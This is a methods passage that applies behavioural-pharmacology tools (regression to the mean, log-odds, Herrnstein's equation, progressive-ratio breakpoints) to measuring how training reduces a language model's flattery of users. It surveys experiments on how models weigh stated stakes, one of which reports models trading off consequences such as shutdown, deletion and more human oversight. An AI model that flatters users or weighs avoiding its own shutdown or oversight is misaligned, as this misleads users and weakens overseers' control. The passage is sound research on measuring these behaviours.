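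*Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) shows that if two sets of measurements are unrelated but have the same mean and spread, the starting value and the percentage reduction will still have a correlation of about 0.71. Taking logarithms doesn't remove this distortion, because the log of a ratio is still a difference that includes the log of the baseline.

Tu's examples include 47 gum lesions that surgeons had treated to make the pockets around the teeth shallower. Deeper pockets improved proportionately less, although the usual test against zero suggests the opposite. The correlation between initial depth and percentage reduction was 0.35, which is significantly above zero. But given how the measurements before and after surgery were related, a correlation of about 0.63 would be expected if percentage reduction did not depend on depth, and 0.35 is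 significantly below that. Similarly, many trials seemed to show that blood pressure drugs worked better in patients with very high pressure, but according to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, the relationship disappeared under more suitable analysis.

Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, derive the size of the bias that comes from measurement error. Let R be the repeatability of the baseline, the share of its variation that reflects real differences between subjects. If errors before and after treatment are independent and equally large, their formula is equivalent to:

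1 + observed slope = R × (1 + true slope)

With a repeatability of 0.8, a treatment whose effect does not depend on the starting level gives a slope of −0.2, and a true slope of −0.5 appears as −0.6. With a repeatability of 0.98, the same treatment gives a slope of only −0.02. The objection is therefore weakest when schedules produce very different rates and the experimenter measures each one for a long time, and much stronger when the baselines differ mainly by chance.

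Statisticians disagree about the remedy. CBU statistics Wiki's *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change* recommends correlating the change with the sum of the two measurements, which in effect tests whether the spread of scores has changed. In its example, ten pairs of unrelated random numbers gave a correlation of 0.60 by the usual method and 0.16 by this one. Fontanari and Santos object that the spread also grows when subjects vary in how they respond to a treatment, even if that variation is unrelated to their starting level. They recommend keeping the uncorrected slope and testing whether it is larger than the measured repeatability alone would produce.

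Comparing drugs can also help test whether measurement error explains the pattern. In *Detrimental effects of atomoxetine on visual signal detection in rats*, low doses of amphetamine made poor and middling performers more accurate and good performers less so. Measurement error could produce that pattern, but it would be expected to do so with every drug, and there was no sign of the pattern with methylphenidate. The amphetamine result is still fragile, because the effects of individual doses did not quite hold up under stricter tests.

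A developer can repeat a baseline test more easily than most pharmacologists can, because fatigue and memory of the first test don't affect a model's results. The developer can run the model from before the training under study twice, on fresh samples of conversations, then use the first run to rank behaviours by starting level and the second as the baseline for measuring each change. The random errors in the two runs are then independent, so they can't create a slope between starting level and change, although noise in the first run will still make a real slope look flatter.

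### From response rates to log-odds

A pigeon's response rate is a number of pecks per minute, but a model's flattery rate is a share of conversations. It can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so percentage points are a poor measure of how strongly training has pushed on a behaviour. Log-odds avoid these limits:

log-odds(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of the behaviour and ln is the natural logarithm. A behaviour at 50% has log-odds of 0, one at 40% has −0.41 and one at 2% has −3.89. Suppose that training lowers the log-odds of three behaviours by exactly 1.5:

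| Before | After | Fall in percentage points | Share of the behaviour that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 23 | 74% |
| 40% | 13% | 27 | 32% |
| 2% | 0.45% | 1.55 | 23% |

The second row is the flattery example. Its rate fell about 17 times as much as the rare behaviour's in percentage points, but the rare behaviour fell more in proportion to its starting rate. A pharmacologist's regression on these figures would also find a slope, because it uses the ratio of the rates before and after training. Yet the odds in every row fell to 22% of their starting value.

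Log-odds suit language models because a model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If training widens the gap between two words' scores by a fixed amount, the log-odds between them move by the same amount, whatever the starting level. This holds only approximately for flattery, because a whole reply involves many such choices.

The choice of scale also affects how real results compare. In Yang and colleagues' Tülu 3 results, agreement with users' opinions rose by 7.2 percentage points and the rate of abandoning correct answers fell by a similar amount, 5.8 points. In log-odds, the changes are 0.72 and 0.23, so the rise in agreement is about three times as large. This is because agreement started much nearer its upper limit, where each percentage point corresponds to a larger change in log-odds.

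Changes in log-odds can mislead when they are calculated from a rate averaged over very different conversations. Suppose a model flatters users in 79% of conversations where they share a draft and in 1% of other conversations, and the two kinds are equally common. The overall rate is 40%. If training lowers the log-odds by 1.5 in both kinds, the overall rate falls to 23% and its log-odds fall by only 0.8. Subtracting 1.5 from the overall log-odds would give a rate of 13%. The developer should calculate the shift separately for each kind of conversation, or for each prompt where there are enough samples.

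Rare behaviours are also harder to measure, because measurements have a floor. In 200 conversations, a behaviour at 0.45% has about a 40% chance of not appearing at all, and the log-odds of zero are undefined. Grader errors also set a floor. If the grader wrongly marked 1% of candid replies as flattering, the rare behaviour in the table would seem to fall from 3.0% to 1.4%, a shift of only 0.74 in log-odds instead of 1.5. The common behaviour's measured shift would still be 1.45, so the developer would see a difference between the two that came entirely from the grader's errors.

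### Comparing behaviours that started at the same level

The amphetamine rule has no obvious counterpart in a trained model. High rates behave differently in animals partly for a physical reason, since a pigeon can peck only so fast and every peck takes time. In Bauer and colleagues' study, a burst of stimulation lasted half a second and presses during it had no effect, so no rat could earn more than 100 bursts in the 50 seconds available. The average maximum was 58.6. Flattering one user does not leave a model with less time to flatter the next. We can't tell from the animal results whether training affects common behaviours more than rare ones, which is a separate empirical question.

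The warning about comparisons does carry over. Researchers often look for a dissociation, in which a treatment changes one behaviour and spares another, and different starting levels can create a false one. Behaviorist Book Club reprints the abstract of an experiment in which animals pressed less during a noise that came before an electric shock. The effect of the noise was measured as the ratio of pressing during the noise to pressing at other times. On d-amphetamine, four animals seemed less affected by the noise, as if the drug had reduced their fear, but often only their pressing at other times had changed. If an animal presses 10 times a minute during the noise and 50 times otherwise, the ratio is 20%. If the ordinary pressing drops to 25, the ratio doubles to 40%, although pressing during the noise has not increased.

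A developer could make a similar mistake with the flattery result. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the model can still work out what users believe, and measures another behaviour that needs this skill, correcting a student's misconception without being asked. The model does this in 2% of conversations before training and 0.45% afterwards. This fall of 1.55 points looks negligible next to the 27-point fall in flattery, so the developer concludes that the skill is intact and the model's values have changed. But both behaviours shifted by the same amount in log-odds, so a partial loss of the skill could explain both falls.

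A better comparison behaviour would also have started near 40%, with both starting levels reported. If flattery fell to 13% and the comparison stayed at 40%, the starting level could not explain the difference. Even then, the model might value pleasing users less, or it might have lost a skill that flattery needs and the comparison does not, such as finding something plausible to praise in a bad essay. The two behaviours might also have reached 40% in different ways, like the pigeons that pecked slowly for different reasons. The model might find one reply easy but seldom favour it, and always attempt the other but often get it wrong. Training that made the model slightly less skilled would then reduce the second more.

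## Response curves that separate reward value from response capacity

To tell whether a drug has reduced a rat's interest in food or its ability to press a lever, researchers measure pressing at several levels of reward, with and without the drug, and compare the two curves. A measurement at a single level can't separate the two explanations. A rat that has partly lost interest in food should still press fast if food becomes plentiful enough, while a rat that can't press quickly will stay slow however much food it could earn.

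### Herrnstein's hyperbola

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed the best-known equation for such a curve in 1970:

B = kR ÷ (R + Re)

- B is the response rate, for example in presses per minute.
- R is the rate of reinforcement for that response, for example in pellets per hour.
- k is the response rate that the animal approaches as reinforcement becomes extremely frequent.
- Re is the rate of reinforcement from everything else the animal could be doing, such as grooming or exploring, in the same units as R.

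*Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* sets out the two assumptions behind the equation. The first is the matching law, which states that animals divide their behaviour between activities in proportion to the reinforcement each one brings. The second is that all the animal's behaviour, including pressing, adds up to the constant k. Pressing therefore makes up a fraction R ÷ (R + Re) of k. This fraction is one half when R equals Re, so Re is also the reinforcement rate at which the animal presses at half its maximum rate.

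In the standard interpretation, k measures the animal's capacity to respond and Re measures its motivation. A drug that makes each pellet worth a third as much has the same effect on the equation as tripling Re, and so does a drug that makes grooming and exploring three times as attractive. A higher Re therefore shows only that food has lost value relative to the alternatives.

Suppose that a rat has k = 100 and Re = 20. One drug triples Re, and another cuts k to 60:

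| Pellets per hour | No drug | Re rises to 60 | k falls to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 20 | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 60 | 75 | 50 | 45 |
| 180 | 90 | 75 | 54 |
| 540 | 96 | 90 | 58 |

At 20 pellets an hour, the drug that lowers reward value and the drug that lowers capacity have similar effects, with the rat pressing 25 and 30 times a minute. At 540 pellets an hour, it presses 90 times a minute on the first drug and 58 on the second. The loss of capacity removes 40% of pressing at every level of reward, while the loss of value reduces pressing most when food is scarce. A loss of value can therefore produce rate-dependency by itself, because the rat was already pressing slowly on the poorer schedules before the drug.

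An experimenter needs some schedules with very high reward rates to use this method. When R is much smaller than Re, the equation is close to B = (k ÷ Re) × R, a straight line that depends only on the ratio of k to Re. A rat with k = 100 and Re = 60 and a rat with k = 33 and Re = 20 would both press about 1.6 times a minute for one pellet an hour, and about three times a minute for two.

### Pimozide and amphetamine on five schedules

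Gene Heyman used the equation to study pimozide and amphetamine in 1983. He used five variable-interval schedules, in which the wait for each reward is unpredictable, as it is in random-interval schedules. Each schedule had a different average wait, which gave him five points on the curve.

Pimozide lowered k and raised the reward rate that the rats needed to reach half of k. On the standard reading, the drug both impaired the rats' capacity to press and made the reward less effective, so both sides in the pimozide dispute were partly right. Intermediate doses of amphetamine increased the share of behaviour that a given reward maintained, as if the reward had become more effective.

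Phillips (1990), a doctoral thesis on dopamine-blocking drugs, used the same equation and found that low doses seemed only to make rewards less effective, while higher doses also impaired movement. But when rewards were scarce, the apparent loss of effectiveness changed over time, and Phillips concluded that artefacts like this compromised the method. Rats on pimozide often press normally at first and slow down later, so the fitted value of Re could depend on when in the session the experimenter runs the schedule with the fewest rewards.

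### Sideways and downward shifts

Experimenters who use brain stimulation as the reward compare curves similarly, but they don't always fit Herrnstein's equation. They plot the rate of pressing against the frequency of the electrical pulses on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a change in Re slides Herrnstein's curve sideways without altering its shape, and a change in k stretches or squashes it vertically. In curve-shift analysis, experimenters interpret a sideways shift as a change in how rewarding the stimulation is and a downward shift as a change in the ability to respond.

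Researchers have tested this interpretation by changing the reward and the task. A stronger current moved the curve left, so rats pressed for pulse frequencies that had previously been too low to interest them. A weaker current moved it right. When rats had to press several times for each burst of stimulation, the curve moved down.

An experimenter can measure a sideways shift by fitting a straight line to the rising part of the curve and finding the frequency at which the line crosses zero. Changes in the maximum rate affect this threshold less than they affect the frequency that produces half the maximum. In one rat, a moderate dose of amphetamine lowered the threshold by 20% and raised the maximum from 57 presses a trial to 63. Across six rats, the drop in the threshold was statistically significant, but the change in the maximum was not. At about three times the dose, most of the rats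 pressed quickly at every frequency tested, and the experimenters could no longer calculate a threshold.

*HIV-1 proteins dysregulate motivational processes and dopamine circuitry* describes a downward shift in the response curve. Rats genetically modified to produce HIV proteins earned fewer sugar rewards than ordinary rats across six sugar concentrations, but they reached half of their own maximum at about the same concentration. The researchers concluded that the modified rats responded less vigorously but were just as sensitive to sugar. They still regarded the effect as motivational, as the paper's title suggests. A lower maximum may mean that an animal won't work hard or that it can't, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

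A sideways shift is especially informative when the curve rises and then falls. Rats drink more of a sugar solution as it gets sweeter, up to a point, and then drink less. Phillips found that the dopamine blocker raclopride moved this curve to the right. This shift reduces drinking of weak solutions and increases drinking of very sweet ones, as if everything tasted less sweet. If the drug only made drinking harder, there would be no obvious reason for rats to drink more of the very sweet solutions.

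### Is the maximum a measure of capacity?

The standard reading holds only if k changes only with ability and Re changes only with motivation. Herrnstein's equation often fits animals' response rates well, and k does change with the physical difficulty of the task. But a 2004 review by Dallery and Soto, cited by Brackney, Cheung and colleagues (2011) in *The Isolation of Motivational, Motoric, and Schedule Effects on Operant Performance*, found that hunger and reward size also affect k. Under some conditions, the difficulty of the response also affects Re.

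If hunger raises k, a drug that only reduced an animal's appetite could lower k, and experimenters using the standard interpretation would mistake the reduced appetite for a motor impairment. One possible remedy is a more general form of the equation, which lets behaviour follow reward more or less closely than strict matching requires. Brackney and colleagues report that this form seems to account for motivational effects that would otherwise appear as changes in k. It has more parameters, so experimenters need data from more schedules to fit it.

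The effect of difficulty on Re is harder to remove. An animal will be less willing to press for a pellet when pressing is hard, so a loss of ability can also reduce motivation.

### Starting to respond and responding quickly

Brackney and colleagues looked at the timing of individual presses instead. Rats on variable-interval schedules press in rapid bouts with longer pauses in between, and the model has four quantities:

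- q is the probability that the rat ends the bout after a press.
- w is the rate of pressing within a bout.
- b is the rate at which a pausing rat starts a new bout.
- δ is the shortest possible time between two presses.

The probability density of an interval of length τ, for τ of at least δ, is:

p(τ) = (1 − q) × w × e^(−w(τ − δ)) + q × b × e^(−b(τ − δ))

The term with w describes intervals within a bout, and the term with b describes pauses between bouts.

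Suppose a rat leaves 0.3 seconds between presses in a bout, pauses for 10 seconds between bouts, and ends a bout after one press in five. The average interval is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.24 seconds, or about 27 presses a minute. Doubling the time between presses within a bout lowers the overall rate only to 24, while doubling the pauses lowers it to 14. A large change in how fast the animal moves can therefore have little effect on the number of presses.

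Brackney and colleagues trained six rats to press two levers for sugar pellets. One lever was near the floor. The other was so high that the rats had to rear up to reach it, and it took about 16 times as much force to press. The researchers detected no difference in the overall rate of pressing, but on the high lever the shortest interval between presses was about 0.03 seconds longer and the rats started fewer bouts of pressing.

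A day without food made the rats start bouts more often and had no detectable effect on the other three quantities. When the researchers later stopped the pellets, the pauses between bouts grew from about 10 seconds to about 100 over the session, but the rats still pressed about every 0.3 seconds within a bout. Hunger and the loss of reward seem mainly to affect whether a rat starts a bout.

A fall in the rate of starting bouts isn't enough to show a loss of motivation, because rats also started fewer bouts when the lever was harder to press. Brackney and colleagues recommend inferring a loss of motivation only if the other quantities stay the same. Their evidence comes from six rats and a single session without food. Pigeons' pecking often doesn't divide clearly into bouts, so the method may not suit every species.

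### A response curve for flattery

A developer could vary how much a model stands to gain by flattering, measure the flattery rate at each level, and compare the curves before and after training. Let *s* be the strength of the added incentive, in units that each raise the log-odds of an attempt by 1, and let *a* be the log-odds of an attempt with no added incentive. Then:

flattery rate = P(success | attempt) × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + s)))

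This is Herrnstein's equation in another form. If *s* is the logarithm of R and *a* is minus the logarithm of Re, it becomes kR ÷ (R + Re), where k is the success rate. Herrnstein's reasoning doesn't apply here, because a model doesn't divide its time between flattery and other activities. The developer would have to check whether a curve of this shape fits.

In the running example, the original model attempts flattery in 50% of conversations and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. After training, either its attempts have fallen to 16.25% or its success rate has fallen to 26%. If the added incentives work equally well on every version of the model, the flattery rates are:

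| Added incentive | Before training | Fewer attempts | Less success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 70% | 47% | 23% |
| 4 | 79% | 73% | 26% |
| 6 | 80% | 79% | 26% |

The model that attempts less often almost catches up with the original, and the model that has lost skill levels off at 26%.

Training might also make the model respond less to incentives. A rat gets the same pellets before and after the drug, but a stated incentive is text, and training can change how a model responds to text. Suppose that the model's attempts have fallen to 16.25%, its skill is intact, and each unit of incentive has a quarter of its former effect. Its flattery rates would be 13%, 19%, 28% and 37%. With 200 conversations at each level, the standard error is about three percentage points, so at an incentive of 4 the developer couldn't distinguish this model from the one that has lost skill.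 Only the rise to 37% at the next level would suggest that the curve hasn't reached its maximum.

A rule would cause a different error, because it would look like a lost ability. If training taught the model never to praise a weak essay, its flattery rate would stay low whatever the incentive.

#### Counting attempts separately

The developer can guard against these errors by measuring attempts and successes directly. To identify attempts, the developer uses the earlier check for trying, which varies what the user hopes to hear. A judge then decides whether each attempt would have pleased the user. A rule against praise should reduce the number of attempts without changing the success rate of those that remain, while a loss of skill should reduce the success rate.

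A loss of skill may also reduce attempts, just as the heavy lever made rats start fewer bouts. In the earlier decision example, the model stopped flattering when its estimated chance of pleasing the user fell from 80% to 40%. Suppose the new estimate is accurate because training has damaged the model's skill. If the developer raises the value of pleasing the user from 2 to 5, praise scores 0.4 × 5 = 2 and a candid review scores 1, so the model flatters again. It then succeeds in only 40% of its attempts, which reveals the lost skill.

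If a model attempts a task less often after training but its success rate holds steady, at both high and low incentives, that is better evidence for a value shift than a drop in attempts alone. If the success rate also falls, these two measurements can't show how much of the drop in attempts comes from lost skill.

### Do stated stakes act as rewards?

Food is a reward for a rat because the rat works for it, but a stake stated in a prompt may not affect a model's behavior. Several recent experiments have tested how models respond to stated stakes, and the results depend on whether the model chooses between options or does a piece of work.

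#### Stakes in choices

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to pick 1, 2 or 3 for that many points. They told the models that the goal was to maximise points, but that choosing 3 would cause a momentary pain of a stated intensity. In other versions, choosing 2 brought pleasure. With neither pain nor pleasure, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs.

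The researchers fitted a curve to each model's choices and calculated the switch point, the intensity at which the chance of picking 3 falls to one half. When pain was given on a numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly picked 3 if the pain was mild and mostly avoided 3 if it was severe. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra point of pain cut the odds of picking 3 to 6% of their previous value. For the small model LLaMA 3.1-8b, the figure was 90%, so its curve was almost flat.

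Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may have given some models an overriding aversion to pain that hides a more graded response. Some models seemed to misread the verbal scale. Claude 3 Opus refused to play about three-quarters of the time when the pain was "extremely intense" but less than a tenth of the time when it was "excruciating". An experimenter who assumed that "excruciating" was the larger stake would have drawn the wrong response curve.

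*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) examined the internal activity of the open model Gemma-2-9B while it played the same game. The model avoided the painful option almost completely at every intensity, but a simple linear formula could recover the stated intensity from its internal activity. Adding a vector for the difference between pleasure and pain changed the model's preference between 2 and 3. A flat curve therefore doesn't show that a model has failed to register the size of the stake. The evidence is limited, because the researchers fitted and scored the formulas on the same prompts, and the wording alone carried much of the information about whether a prompt described pain or pleasure.

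In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain and pleasure with consequences that might matter to an AI system, including fewer processors, shutdown, deletion, more human oversight and free time. They tested eight models with six consequences. The model's choices varied significantly with the intensity of the consequence in 23 of the 48 combinations, but the researchers judged only five to show coherent trade-offs. A developer can't assume that a consequence that works on one model will work on another, or that a different consequence will work on the same model.

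Response curves can also be abrupt when the consequences fall on someone else. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided whether a user should accept money for an inconvenience. Llama and DeepSeek accepted about one euro for any electric shock below roughly 67% of the maximum intensity. Testing only shocks below that level would have made the models look indifferent to the user's pain.

#### Stakes in work

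Stated stakes have had much less effect on how well models do a task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The resulting rankings predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated text, for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who didn't know the stakes preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

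The models could do better work when the prompt asked for it. When the prompt stressed that the competition was important and that the models had to perform well, judges preferred their entries 76.8% of the time. The models did worse work for harmful causes, winning 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no stated outcome. So the information about the sponsor affected their work, but their own rankings of the outcomes had no detectable effect on their effort.

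Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, offered 23 models money for correct answers on eight tasks and also found no significant effect. The models had no room to improve on some tasks, such as addition, where they got every answer right without payment, but they did on others, such as sudoku, where they solved only 25% of the puzzles. However, a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, including reasoning, may have kept the models from working much harder.

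*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that statements such as "you are graded on accuracy" had no effect in any of the four tasks where the researchers tried them. It distinguishes these statements from binding incentives, which change the task's payoffs. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), the model GPT-OSS-20B hedged more when promised a reward for caution than when promised one for confident answers. At the higher of two reasoning settings, it solved 19 of 24 problems with the promise for caution and 16 with the promise for confidence. At the lower setting, there was no difference.

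*Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, found that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on the recipient. Persistence is closer to an animal's breakpoint than to the quality of its work, so a model may keep going longer for a cause it favours without doing each step any better.

These results are more encouraging for a flattery curve than they first appear. The design works best if stakes change how often the model attempts flattery but not how often its attempts succeed. Attempting flattery is a choice, while success depends on the quality of the reply, and the experiments suggest that stakes are more likely to affect choices than quality.

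#### Making the stakes more credible

A developer also needs to keep the rest of the prompt the same, because sycophancy is sensitive to wording. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement was 93% with a casual prompt, 5% with a neutral one and 2% with an expert one. A sentence about stakes could reduce flattery just by making the conversation more formal. Mikaelson and colleagues controlled for wording by including a stake of zero, so the prompt mentioned the consequence even when there was none.

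*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses another control, which keeps the wording of the options the same while changing their consequences. The model chooses between gambling for tokens and taking a sure number of them. A separate explanation links the final number of tokens to extra processors, stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, or money for a person at ten dollars a token. A developer could similarly have the model earn tokens for pleasing users and vary what the tokens are for.

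*The Pain Axis* (2026) makes the consequence real. The researchers steer a model with a vector they associate with a pain-like state and give the model a button that switches the steering off. They then offer increasingly valuable alternatives to pressing it. In one condition the prompt doesn't explain what the buttons do, and in another the relief button secretly does nothing. If a model learns to press only the button that works, its behaviour can't come simply from the description of the reward. It might still come from another effect of the steering, such as disruption to the model's normal processing.

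A developer should first test the stakes on the original model. If its attempts at flattery don't increase as the stakes rise, there is no curve to compare with the trained model's. A direct instruction to please the user may still reveal the maximum flattery rate, since models respond to instructions to try harder. But the instruction specifies which outcome to pursue, so this test can't show how much weight the model would have given that outcome without it.

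## Progressive-ratio tests and the price a model will pay

A response curve shows how behaviour changes as the reward grows, whereas a progressive-ratio test keeps the reward the same and increases the work needed to get it. A rat has to press the lever more times for each new pellet, and the experimenter records the most presses it completes for one pellet before giving up. Many pharmacologists treat this number, called the breakpoint, as a measure of how much the animal wants the reward.

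### Hodos's procedure

Hodos (1961), in *Progressive ratio as a measure of reward strength*, tested four rats in this way. The procedure has four steps:

1. The rat makes a small number of presses and gets a reward.
2. The requirement rises by a fixed amount. With a step of five, the rat needs 5 presses for the first reward, 10 for the next, then 15, 20 and so on.
3. The rat continues until it stops pressing.
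4. The experimenter takes the last run it completed as the breakpoint. A rat that completes 60 presses and quits partway through the next 65 has a breakpoint of 60.

Hodos varied the concentration and volume of the reward and how hungry the rats were, and found that the size of the final run was related to both the reward and the rats' hunger.

Many laboratories now raise the requirement in growing steps. The *n*th reward requires 5 × e^(0.2*n*) − 5 presses, rounded to a whole number. The first six rewards require 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 presses, the tenth 32, the fifteenth 95 and the sixteenth 118. A rat that stops partway through the run of 118 has a breakpoint of 95. It has earned 15 pellets with 450 presses, and the last pellet took more presses than the first nine combined.

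Laboratories use different rules to decide when a rat has stopped responding. Using the same sequence, Olarte-Sánchez, Valencia-Torres and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule*, counted a rat as having stopped after five minutes without a press. *Mobilization of endocannabinoids by midbrain dopamine neurons is required for the encoding* describes sessions that ended after 20 minutes without a reward, and in *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors* the limit was 60 minutes. A rat that rests for ten minutes and then resumes pressing has reached its breakpoint only under the first rule.

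Tsibulsky and Norman (2021), in *Methodological and analytical issues of progressive ratio schedules*, used rats' behaviour to set a limit on pauses. Rats working for cocaine rarely paused for 7.5 minutes or more until a dose required many presses, so Tsibulsky and Norman treat a pause of that length as the endpoint. They would also count the presses in the unfinished run if it had more than the last completed one. The usual definition gave a breakpoint 12% lower than theirs.

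### What else moves a breakpoint

Hunger raises breakpoints, as expected. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues kept rats at 80% of their normal weight, and breakpoints fell when the rats were later given unlimited food in their home cages. The type of food had a less consistent effect. Breakpoints for corn oil and sugar solution did not differ in this experiment, although the same laboratory had earlier found higher breakpoints for corn oil using the same two rewards.

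The breakpoint also depends on factors that have little to do with how much the animal wants the food. According to Olarte Sanchez, Valencia Torres and colleagues, in *Effect of Orexin-B-Saporin Induced Lesions of the Lateral Hypothalamus*, these include the height of the lever and the size of the step. Step size may matter because it changes how much a rat has pressed and eaten by the time it reaches a given requirement. On the growing sequence, a rat completes the 95-press requirement after 450 presses in total. With a fixed step of five, it does so after 950 presses and has eaten 19 pellets instead of 15, so it may be both more tired and less hungry.

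Satiation can also hide the appeal of a large reward, because the rat fills up sooner. *Altered Risk-Based Decision Making following Adolescent Alcohol Use Results from an Imbalance* checked for this in rats that earned one, two or four pellets per reward. After each test, the rats could press for 15 minutes and get a pellet for every press. They pressed at about the same rate whatever the earlier reward had been, so fullness probably did not explain any differences in their breakpoints.

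Training history also affects the results. Olarte Sanchez and colleagues used a method described below to estimate the value of food from their rats' pressing, and the estimate rose steadily over 60 daily sessions. They waited for 110 sessions before operating on the rats. If an experimenter gives a drug earlier than that, practice can raise the breakpoint while the drug lowers it.

A high breakpoint may also come from compulsive repetition. In *Early Alterations in Operant Performance and Prominent Huntingtin Aggregation*, six rats carrying a gene for Huntington's disease reached higher breakpoints than six ordinary rats. They also made more presses after a pellet had arrived but before they fetched it, which a stronger desire for food would not easily explain.

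If a drug lowers the breakpoint, the rat may value the food less, find each press harder, tire sooner or fill up faster. One simple check is to test the animal when each reward requires the least work. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, mice earned fewer rewards on a progressive ratio when the experimenters activated a particular group of neurons. When each reward required a single nose poke, the same mice collected rewards as quickly as the comparison mice and moved about normally, so they could still make the response and still wanted the food. But this check can't rule out a loss of stamina, which would appear only when the work is long.

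### Holding the lever down

A drug that makes animals restless causes the opposite problem. On a progressive ratio every press counts, so an animal that presses more for any reason will reach a higher ratio. In *A Novel Strategy for Dissecting Goal-Directed Action and Arousal Components*, Bailey, Jensen and colleagues designed a task in which restlessness doesn't help. A mouse had to hold the lever down for two seconds to get milk, and each further reward required a hold 13% longer. The tenth hold took 6 seconds and the twentieth about 20. If the mouse let go early, the timer reset.

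Hungry mice earned more rewards on this task than well-fed ones, and mice working for sugar solution earned more when it was sweeter. Other tests used a dose of methamphetamine known to make mice hyperactive. On an ordinary progressive ratio, the drug increased both presses and rewards. On the hold-down task, the drugged mice kept working for 112 minutes on average instead of 63, and their failed attempts rose from 31 to 167, but they did not earn significantly more milk. Most of the extra presses lasted less than two seconds, which was too short to earn a reward.

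Bailey and colleagues concluded that this dose raised general activity but did not change goal-directed motivation. The results are also consistent with the drug making the milk more attractive but the mice too restless to hold still for it. The length of their longer holds is some evidence against this explanation, because it did not change with the drug, whereas hunger and sweeter rewards had both increased it.

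### Killeen's model

Another remedy is to use the whole session, because the breakpoint discards everything except the moment the animal stops. The psychologist Peter Killeen proposed a theory in which the rate of pressing depends on how strongly a reward activates the animal, how fast the animal can respond, and how closely the schedule ties presses to rewards. Many laboratories have applied an early version of it to progressive ratios:

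R = ζ ÷ δ − N ÷ a

- R is the overall response rate, in presses per second.
- N is the number of presses required for the next reward.
- a is the time, in seconds, for which one reward keeps the animal active. Researchers use it as an index of the reward's value.
- δ is the shortest time in which the animal can make a press, which serves as an index of motor capacity.
- ζ describes how closely the schedule ties presses to rewards, and is close to 1 when ratios are long.

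If ζ is 1, the rate reaches zero when N equals a ÷ δ. The predicted breakpoint is therefore the reward's value divided by the response time, and halving the value lowers it exactly as much as doubling the response time. The rates on the way there are different. Suppose a rat has a = 48 and δ = 0.4. One drug halves a and another doubles δ:

| Presses required | No drug | Value halved | Response time doubled |
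|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 140 per minute | 130 | 65 |
| 20 | 125 | 100 | 50 |
| 40 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 60 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both drugs cut the breakpoint from 120 to 60. But when food requires eight presses, the rat that values food less works almost as fast as before, while the rat with slower movements works at less than half its normal speed.

A later version treats the pause after each reward separately from the pressing that follows. If T is the time the rat took to earn its previous reward, including the pause, then:

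pause = T₀ + k × T

rate while pressing = 1 ÷ (δ × (1 + T ÷ a))

T₀ is the shortest pause, and k sets how much the pause lengthens as rewards take longer to earn. T grows as each reward requires more presses, so the rat waits longer before it starts and then presses more slowly. When T equals a, the rat presses at half its maximum speed.

Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues fitted this version to the data from their rats. Unlimited food lowered a for both sugar and corn oil and had no detectable effect on δ, as the theory predicts. The rats paused longer after corn oil, possibly because it is thick and they spent more time cleaning their faces. Separating the pauses was useful because in an overall response rate they would look like slowness or reluctance.

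Studies using the model have found evidence of both value changes and motor impairments. Olarte-Sánchez, Valencia-Torres and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of SKF-83566 and haloperidol on performance on progressive ratio schedules*, found that haloperidol lowered *a* and left response time and pausing unchanged. This supports the researchers in the pimozide dispute who thought dopamine blockers make food less rewarding. Other researchers had proposed that orexin-producing cells in a brain region linked to appetite regulate the value of food, partly because drugs acting on orexin changed the breakpoint. In another study, Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues used a toxin to destroy about half of these cells. The toxin disrupted the rats' pressing, but it affected their maximum rate and not *a*, which suggests a motor impairment.

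The fitted parameters also call for caution. THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, raised *a* for sugar from 23 seconds to 31 at a middle dose without significantly changing the breakpoint. This may be a real effect that the breakpoint doesn't reflect, but it could easily be chance, because the researchers tested four parameters with each of three foods and only this combination changed. The model also ignores the fact that rats often press in bouts, so a change in how often they start a bout could alter the fitted δ.

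*Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation* uses a simpler version of the same idea, measuring motor output by the peak response rate and motivation by how quickly that rate declines. Treatments had largely the same effects under two very different sequences of response requirements, which gives some reassurance that results from different laboratories can be compared.

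None of these equations applies directly to a language model. How fast a model produces text depends mostly on its size and the hardware, so δ has no useful counterpart. It is still useful to record, at each work requirement, how often the model chooses to continue and how many mistakes it makes when it does.

### Measuring a block again and again

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, treated a measuring task as a progressive-ratio test. A model estimates the height of a block that is between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height, and the model can take any number of measurements before it answers.

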